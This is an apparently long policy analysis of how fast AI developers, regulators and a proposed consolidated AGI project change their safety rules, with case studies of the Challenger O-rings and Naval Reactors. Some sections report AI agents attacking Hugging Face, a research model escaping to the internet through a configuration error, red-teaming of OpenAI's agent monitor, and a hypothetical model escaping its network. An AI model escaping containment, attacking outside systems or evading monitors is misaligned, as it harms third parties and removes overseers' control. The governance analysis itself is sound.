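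Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. Because the pledge is voluntary and has no agreed terms, OpenAI decides what counts as keeping it.

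The ban on publishing results about internal models also reduces the time saved. If Transluce finds a dangerous skill in an unreleased model, OpenAI learns of it at once, but legislators and the public do not. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In 2024, OpenAI gave this committee the authority to delay releases. The committee could act quickly, but it belongs to the organisation whose work it judges.

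Evaluators also cannot order a change. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A bank examiner works for an authority that can compel the bank to act, whereas METR can only publish its conclusions and hope that Anthropic, or someone with power over Anthropic, responds. A developer could give the findings more force by promising in its binding framework to pause a model when evaluators report a specified result, although it could still delete the promise before they report it.

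### What the evaluators have produced

Some of the work is already public. On 20 October, before its review of automated research at Anthropic, METR published a review of what the same August risk report said about misaligned models. Separately, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI could start fixing without waiting for any rule.

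Publication takes longer than discovery. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) tested the process at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report came out on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended on 16 March. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. If each report took two months to prepare, the newest published evidence would never be more than about five months old. In five months the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.4, close to the figure for an organisation that revises its own rules every quarter.

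By early December, OpenAI's four assessments had apparently produced no published results. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to check, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers. METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz considers closer to contract work than to an outside check.

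### Lenient verifiers

Critics of private verification usually point to the credit-rating agencies. Before 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and an agency that was too strict could lose the business to a rival. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. A regulatory market for AI would have the same incentives if developers could choose their verifier. An AI verifier's mistakes might also stay hidden until a disaster, whereas mortgage defaults revealed the bad ratings within a few years.

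The main pressure on today's evaluators is that they depend on AI companies to invite them, which gives them a reason not to offend those companies. Both AI companies choose their evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual staff. Money is a lesser pressure. METR accepts no payment for its reviews, although companies give it access and free use of their models, and Transluce is working for OpenAI unpaid.

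METR has so far been willing to criticise a developer. In May 2026 it concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and criticised the staff survey behind it. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. This is encouraging, but one case doesn't show how a company would treat a critic whose findings threatened a major release.

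Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a friendly verifier. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) randomly assigned environmental auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. The result does not show that random assignment would work alone, because the repeated measurements were part of the treatment, and it is much harder to repeat a measurement of a model's willingness to deceive than one of pollution.

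Legislators could also make verifiers liable for negligent approvals. A small nonprofit verifier could not pay for a catastrophe, so it would need insurance, and the insurer would have its own reasons to check the verifier's work. But liability may discourage new methods, because a verifier sued after an accident can defend itself more easily if it used the same test as other verifiers.

Revoking a verifier's licence is faster than a lawsuit, provided that the authority can detect poor work and is willing to lose the verifier. When only a handful of organisations are qualified, revoking one's licence could leave several developers without a verifier, so regulators would be tempted to give a warning instead.

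### A shortage of evaluators

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time reading internal documents and some things would go unreviewed. His job gives him an interest in larger audits, but METR's record supports his argument. METR already skips some model releases for lack of staff, and it now has people working on both Anthropic and OpenAI.

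The shortage also weakens the case for a market. If the same few specialists check every leading company, they face little competition, and a blind spot in METR's methods could affect several developers at once. Random assignment would be difficult too, because companies worry that an evaluator will carry secrets to a competitor. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly for this reason, and METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues on other projects with the company. More money would help train evaluators, but developers can outbid nonprofits for them.

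### Access that a company can refuse

Voluntary testing also depends on companies continuing to hand over their models. In November 2023, leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit to let governments test new models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access. A company is most likely to refuse when it is in a hurry or expects a bad result, which is when the test matters most.

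Publicity deters some refusals of evaluators' requests. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its own conclusions, and Apollo can explain how redactions limited what it could establish. But a company willing to accept the embarrassment can still refuse access to its model, so only a legal duty to give access would resolve the problem. Neither the EU code, which a company can leave, nor SB 813 imposes such a duty.

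## How fast companies have changed their own safety policies, and in which direction

AI companies can change their own safety policies without anyone's permission. The best-known policies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Their version histories are the best available evidence of how companies revise safety rules when they are free to do so.

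Anthropic and OpenAI keep these policies separate from the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### Version histories

The table's Anthropic entries come from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version as of August. The last column is a judgment about each version's main changes.

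| Version | Date | Days since the previous one | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version | – |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Longer interval between full tests and less detailed safeguards, but a new threshold for AI research and more internal reports | Both |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New weapons threshold, but no more promise to define tests one safety level ahead | Both |
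| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider | Loosened |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Pledge to pause dropped, regular risk reports added | Both |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Threshold for AI research reworded, freedom to pause stated | Clarified |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Trustees can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened |
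| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons redrawn | Unclear |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Fewer employees see unredacted reports, but Anthropic must disclose when it redacts the public ones | Both |
| OpenAI, first version | December 2023 | – | First version | – |
| OpenAI, second version | 15 April 2025 | About 480 | More dangerous models can be released, but with a stricter account of what makes safeguards sufficient | Both |
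| Google DeepMind, first version | May 2024 | – | First version | – |
| Google DeepMind, second version | February 2025 | About 260 | Recommended security levels and an approach to deceptive models | Mostly tightened |
| Google DeepMind, third version | September 2025 | About 230 | Manipulation and resistance to shutdown added to the risks | Mostly tightened |

The median interval between Anthropic's revisions was 44 days, but most of them were small. Anthropic first rewrote its policy 392 days after the original, and rewrote it again 497 days later. OpenAI took about 16 months to replace its first version. These gaps are closer to the two-year review of the EU's code than to the quarterly cycle a company could in theory manage. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about ninefold in 392 days and 17-fold in 497.

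Anthropic's board approved four revisions of the company's safety policy between February and July 2026, on average 34 days apart, so the need for formal approval has not prevented frequent changes. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic then publishes the new text by the day it takes effect, a stricter deadline than the 30 days that state laws allow for binding frameworks.

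### Limits on faster updates

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy named particular tests. In version 2.0, the company instead required itself to argue that a model is far enough from a dangerous threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It also stopped listing individual safeguards for the next safety level and specified the result they had to achieve. Both changes replaced a fixed requirement with an open-ended duty, much as legislators do when they expect the technology to change.

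Testing takes longer than editing a policy. The first version of Anthropic's policy required a full round of tests every three months, and Anthropic (2026) says on its page of policy updates that it finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because it thought the shorter one had pushed staff to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. A developer could probably still rewrite its policy every three months, but Anthropic's experience suggests it would often have to do so without a full new round of tests.

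Some evidence takes even longer to gather, regardless of who writes the rules. In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes a large laboratory trial meant to help determine how much its models increase the risk of biological weapons. The results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

### Small changes that mattered

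Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company first released a model under ASL-3. ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. The previous version explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the attackers the security measures had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

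Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the main danger at this level was that many people might use an unprotected model to make weapons, and that this was more likely to result from a method for getting around the safeguards than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may be right, but the company lowered a requirement days before it had to meet it, and it did not need approval from anyone outside.

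Redefining a threshold can have as much effect as removing a safeguard. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in February, April and July 2026. Since July, the threshold applies if models could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. The second condition also requires that automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic specified that the threshold does not apply if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows.

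This wording soon mattered, because METR estimated in October that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but the company is close enough that the choice of definition could determine which safeguards and reviews are required.

Before OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, it had promised not to release a model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new version, it could release a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also moved political manipulation out of the framework and into its terms of service.

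OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the same revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can demand better safeguards while allowing more dangerous models to be released with them. The exception for rivals, a marginal-risk clause, is harder to defend on safety grounds. The EU's AI Office has since said companies may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

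### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy used "if-then" commitments, which required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, so it would have to stop if it could not build them in time.

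Anthropic gave three main reasons for dropping this promise in version 3.0. First, capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness, so a crossed threshold was unlikely to lead to joint action. Third, one company might not be able to build the safeguards for later levels by itself. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

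These reasons all involve competition. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

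Anthropic replaced the pledge with three narrower promises. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, those that reach its threshold for automated research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead in building a highly capable model | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
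| Every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards for its own highly capable models, with delays if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, whatever the level of the models | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says this situation has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for, so the commitments are weakest in the case that prompted the rewrite. Version 3.1 clarifies that the company may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but because pausing is optional, outsiders cannot hold the company to it.

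The rewrite also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress toward them. Existing safeguards stayed in place, but Anthropic moved protection against theft by states from its own future commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

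Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned commitments that others had relied on, including its pledge not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the old pledge was never absolute. Williams and Freund, in the GovAI commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The first version of the policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", and the second broadened the exception. But many readers took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

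Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to support it on balance. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the footnote, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because the footnote would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little extra danger. The old thresholds had a similar fault, since a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so means it faces a pause.

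Williams and Freund still see a loss, because a company that broke its pledge by releasing a dangerous model would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. A company that admits an unacceptable risk in a report and then justifies the release will not provoke the same reaction. Anthropic also used to start with strong future safeguards and lower them if competitors did not follow. It now starts with weaker ones and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most capable models.

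Ambiguous tests are a good reason to rewrite a threshold, but they do not by themselves justify dropping a pledge to pause. When Anthropic could not rule out a danger in 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it could have treated later thresholds the same way. Anthropic's case for dropping the pledge therefore depends mostly on the claim that a pause by one company would make the world less safe. That claim depends on how careless the other companies are, how long the pause would last and whether anyone would respond to it.

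### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Being able to change a safety policy within a day is of little help before anyone knows that the policy needs changing.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes an immediate halt to research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

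OpenAI wrote new rules while the work was stopped. It required stronger isolation for risky workloads and monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, and extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

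An internal rule can take effect this fast because the company can stop whatever does not yet comply. On 18 August, much of the work on Astra was still waiting to move to more secure systems. Legislators normally give firms months to prepare for a new duty, since stopping an entire industry would be far more disruptive. OpenAI accepted the disruption of stopping part of its own research. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computation for investigating the attack alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

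OpenAI's slowdown of Astra was short. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The large training run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, as announced in its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the company first suspected that Astra was that dangerous.

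OpenAI justified the release by the strength of its safeguards and did not invoke the exception for rivals. Its 2023 framework also measured risk after safeguards, so it might also have allowed Astra's release. But under both versions, OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

None of this appears in the framework's version history. OpenAI changed its working rules within days and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, but had apparently not published a new version by mid-November. The existing text was then 19 months old, long enough for the time horizon to grow about 27-fold. A published policy can lag well behind what a company does, and outsiders have to piece together the current rules from blog posts.

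It is also unclear who will revise the framework. OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the original version. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### The second pause

The August rules did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. This time it had AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. It also cut frontier training off from the live internet.

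OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced the resumption on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research it had fixed the weaknesses they had found in its monitoring, to the extent that they affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

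The second overhaul took less time than the first and may well have been better, since OpenAI tested its containment against its strongest models before restarting. But the people who approved the August restart had also thought the first overhaul was sufficient. Revising quickly let OpenAI correct a mistake in 11 days, but it also let the company resume training in August under controls that failed within a month.

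Some of the caution lasted beyond the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had launched the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

### Companies and public authorities compared

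| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after OpenAI's discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents and begins to contain them | 0 |
| 23 July | Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations | 3 |
| 7 August | OpenAI adds monitoring for Astra | 18 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its new rules and the two-week pause | 29 |
| 24 August | European Commission sends its first formal information requests | 35 |
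| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | 39 |
| 20 September | New incident; OpenAI's second pause begins | 62 |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | 73 |
| 9 October | Commission's Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control | 81 |
| 6 November | Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents | 109 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 119 |

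Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, stopped its external cyber evaluations within three days of OpenAI's discovery. The Commission made its first formal requests more than a month after Anthropic stopped. By the time the Commission asked detailed questions about the incidents, OpenAI had stopped and restarted training twice.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the authorities. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August. OpenAI could stop its own work on a suspicion, whereas an authority needs legal grounds and evidence that will hold up if challenged. Authorities can also open inquiries without announcing them, so the public dates may overstate the gap. Governments sometimes act much faster, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

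The companies stopped dangerous work and changed their controls, while the Commission asked for information and California sought a judgment about past conduct. None of the public authorities' steps in the table specified what OpenAI had to fix before it could resume training. Only internal policy was fast enough for that decision, and OpenAI set the conditions itself.

### The influence of competition

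Anthropic cited competition as a reason for the most important loosening of its safety policy, and OpenAI's 2025 exception explicitly depends on what rivals release. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without action by regulators.

Yet within five months of version 3.0, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some of their work, though no rule required it. This weakens the claim that competition makes every unilateral pause impossible, but it does not refute Anthropic's argument about long pauses. OpenAI's pauses lasted 11 days and two weeks, customers could still use its products, and a third incident might have harmed it more than the delay. Pausing for a year to build protection against state attackers would be much harder, and no leading company has tried it.

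Rivalry has also pushed companies toward stricter policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies have since introduced filters against biological misuse similar to Anthropic's. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy includes a promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies may also copy that version's looser requirements without adopting its new risk reports.

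The version histories cannot show how a developer without rivals would behave. Such a developer could not use rivals racing ahead as an excuse, but it would also have no competitor with better safeguards to learn from or to fear being compared with. Some of the loosening might have happened even without competition. Anthropic did not blame competitors when it doubled the interval between tests or excluded more insiders from its security standard. It cited rushed work and a different view of the threat, and a developer without rivals could reach the same conclusions just as quickly.

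## The internal safety policy of a single consolidated project

No government appears to have founded a consolidated project for frontier AI, so the evidence on how one would treat its own safety rules comes from detailed proposals and from single-operator programmes in other fields. Most of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people can do.

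### What the proposals say about safety decisions

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest version. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe before slowly building stronger ones. If it could not prove they were safe, it would stop building until new evidence or a breakthrough appeared. The proposal doesn't specify who would judge the proof or address political feasibility. *Taking control* (2023), which builds on it, adds that a global limit on computation would let MAGIC do its research without getting locked into a race.

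The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint for a European institution modelled partly on the physics laboratory CERN, is more specific about who decides. The institution's leadership and a board of independent experts would draft its safety framework, and a board of national representatives would approve it. The experts and the director of security would then check that staff followed it from day to day. A second document would list capability thresholds at which the institution has to change its structure, for example by vetting staff more strictly or adding a check before a release. The institution would not have a monopoly but would work alongside the American and Chinese companies, and it would base its safety framework on the EU's code of practice and the companies' own policies.

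The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a third model. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains his draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States and eight allies would found the project, hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and forbid other training runs above 10^27 FLOP unless the project approved them. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Agreement on the project's safety policy would need two-thirds of the votes, as would major decisions, including when to deploy a model. MacAskill tentatively supports such a project but expects many of his details to be wrong.

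An earlier analysis from the same research organisation, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), is more sceptical. It sets out the case for and against merging Western AGI development and calls the balance very unclear. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

### A policy change inside the project

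Suppose such a project is training its next model. Its policy assumes that the model cannot escape the closed network it runs on, and evaluators test this assumption after each fifth of the planned training computation. At the second test, on 2 March, the model escapes in three of 20 attempts.

The safety staff halt the run that afternoon. They spend the next three days repeating the test, in case the test itself is faulty, and on 6 March they send the director a two-page amendment to the policy. It removes the model's access to tools during training and requires a test after every 5% of the planned computation. The engineers object that the extra tests will add nine days to the run. The director hears both sides and signs the amendment on 9 March. The next day the engineers restart training under the new rule, from the last version that passed.

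The latency is eight days. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 5% in that time.

A company can move just as fast, as OpenAI did when it rewrote its rules during the August pause. The consolidated project's advantage is that its amendment covers all frontier development at once. If five companies were building frontier models and one of them made this discovery, the other four would keep their old rules until they learned of it and chose to act, or until a public authority forced them to.

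The eight-day figure also depends on the director having the power to sign. Under the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, the national representatives approve the framework. If they met every three months and the amendment just missed a meeting, the time horizon would grow by about 70% before the next one. Forethought's draft treaty requires a two-thirds vote to agree the safety policy but leaves unclear whether later amendments need one too. Its list of major decisions doesn't include starting or stopping a training run, so the United States could apparently decide that alone.

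### What disappears along with public rulemaking

The project saves time by leaving out steps that a public authority has to take. Each of them protects somebody.

| Step in public rulemaking | What it protects | What could replace it inside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | Outsiders can point out mistakes, and the people affected get a hearing | Review by staff who don't work on the model, and by cleared outside experts |
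| Equal treatment of firms | A rule cannot favour one company over its competitors | Nothing, if there is only one developer; but member states may still favour their own contractors |
| Legal certainty | Firms know the rules before they invest, and have time to comply | Little, since staff can stop work and follow new instructions the same day |
| Court review | A judge can strike down an arbitrary rule, or one without evidence behind it | An appeal to the members' board |
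| Disclosure of the evidence | The public can check the reasons for a rule | Access for inspectors who keep the evidence secret |

Equal treatment and legal certainty mainly protect companies from the state and from one another, so a project without competitors loses little by dropping them. The public also benefits from the other three. Without those, outsiders might never learn what the project's limits are, and anyone who thought them too low would have no draft to comment on and no court to complain to.

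Secrecy does have one advantage, which is that the project's safety staff can act on the evidence without disclosing it to outsiders. In the example, a public authority would have to explain its rule without publishing a method for escaping a secure network, and the company that made the discovery might not want competitors to learn how its model did it.

The ban on everyone else would still be public law, and it would go out of date like other compute thresholds. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP, to be lowered as training becomes more efficient. Training DeepSeek-V3 a year later took roughly three times as much compute, so that limit would now forbid models well short of the frontier. MacAskill's limit is a thousand times higher than theirs. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project could change the limit, which should be much faster than asking each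 member's legislature, but the project would then decide how much its potential competitors may do.

### Whether a monopoly removes the pressure to loosen

Hausenloy and colleagues use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up by choosing a safer design. A model with direct access to the internet and more computation is more capable and sells better, so competition favours it even if it is less safe. A project with no competitors could choose the safer design without losing customers or its lead. Forethought's draft describes the same benefit as breathing space, and suggests that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The main reasons Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge to pause would also be much weaker for such a project, since they depended on what competitors might do.

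The claim holds only if the project has no rival, and a Western project might still have one in China. Forethought is uncertain how a merger would affect that race. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might merge its own projects in response and try harder to steal the model. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop at the crucial moment. MAGIC avoids this problem only by assuming that all the leading powers join and can verify one another's compliance. MacAskill would invite China as an ordinary member because he presumes that Washington would not accept it as a founder.

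Other pressures can take the place of competition. MacAskill wants training runs three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, and he expects the largest run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Governments that spend that much will want results by a certain date. Under his proposal, the countries that vote on the safety policy would also own shares and receive profits, so they would lose money from a delay. Forethought points out that teams within a single project can also race each other.

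A monopoly would also lose the benefits of competition. Rival companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research partly to look more responsible than the others. They have also copied each other's safeguards. Forethought therefore expects the net benefit from ending the race between Western companies to be smaller than it first appears, particularly if regulation could have restrained them anyway.

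### The Space Shuttle's booster seals

The Space Shuttle is a good test of the claim because NASA operated the only shuttles and wrote its own safety rules for them. The shuttle competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites, but no other American organisation flew people into space.

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, and rubber rings called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (June 1986) explains that NASA had classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that a failure could destroy the vehicle and that nothing would back them up. After a flight in spring 1985, one joint showed erosion of its secondary ring, a sign that the primary ring had failed. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster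 project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a launch constraint on the next flight, 51-F, and on all later ones.

This was a quick update to a safety rule. NASA imposed the constraint a little over two months after the flight, and did not have to go through a legislature or a comment period.

Mulloy then waived the constraint for one flight after another. The internal report on the problem, which the Rogers Commission went through at a hearing, gave technical reasons for letting 51-F go ahead, including a leak check and tests in which damaged seals had held. It also recorded that the constraint no longer applied to five later flights. A handwritten note on the last page read "constraint can be lifted by project manager". Jesse Moore, who headed the flight readiness review, did not know that Mulloy had imposed and then waived the constraint. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported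 the commission's finding that the paperwork for the whole chain of reviews never mentioned the constraint.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died, according to the NASA history *The Challenger Accident*. Hot gas had leaked through a joint between two booster segments. A different type of joint had prompted the constraint, but the two types relied on similar seals.

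Schedule pressure discouraged NASA from pausing to fix safety problems, much as competition is supposed to. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year, and enforcing the constraint would have grounded every shuttle. Being the only operator may even have made it harder to pause, because the payloads had few other ways into space. A consolidated AI project could face similar pressure if all its member countries depended on its models and had no other supplier.

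The constraint was still up to date when NASA ignored it, as the evidence behind it was less than a year old. NASA had recognised the hazard and written a rule, but the rule failed because one manager, who was responsible for keeping the boosters flying, could set it aside without the officials above him hearing of it.

### Naval reactors

Naval Reactors, the American programme that designs and oversees the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants, also writes its own safety requirements and has no competitor. NASA (2003) studied it to find practices to copy. Between 1948 and that study, the programme developed 27 plant designs and accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation.

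Naval Reactors held full responsibility for both the programme and its safety. NASA found that safety was so much a part of everyone's work there that Naval Reactors didn't need a separate safety office. Critical decisions required the agreement of every relevant technical manager as well as the programme manager, so the programme manager could not push one through just to keep to a schedule. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, management had to encourage opposing views and make sure that someone examined it critically. By its own account, the programme very rarely approves a waiver.

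Under these rules, Mulloy could not have lifted the constraint by making an entry on a form. Naval Reactors evidently saw the relevance of the Challenger accident, since it ran a training session on it that NASA staff attended in May 2003.

The Navy separates the roles more formally in SUBSAFE, its programme for keeping submarines watertight and able to surface. A presentation by Eccles shows three parties to certification: the programme manager, an independent technical authority and an independent authority for safety and quality. In both naval programmes, the person with a deadline needs the consent of people with a different job.

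NASA's reforms after Challenger did not prevent the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. Admiral Harold Gehman, who had led the Columbia investigation, warned at a later hearing against relying on senior managers to step in once cost and schedule pressures returned, SpaceNews reported. He wanted a permanent process in which staff could raise and settle such problems without those managers.

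The comparison with AI has limits. Naval Reactors worked with a few long-standing contractors and introduced a new plant design about every two years on average, building on long experience with earlier ones. A frontier developer has a new model every few months, and nobody has thousands of years of operating experience with anything like it. The evidence on the two programmes is also uneven. A commission investigated the Challenger disaster through hearings and witnesses, while NASA's account of Naval Reactors came largely from meetings with the programme's own staff, one of whom signed the report to confirm the description's accuracy.

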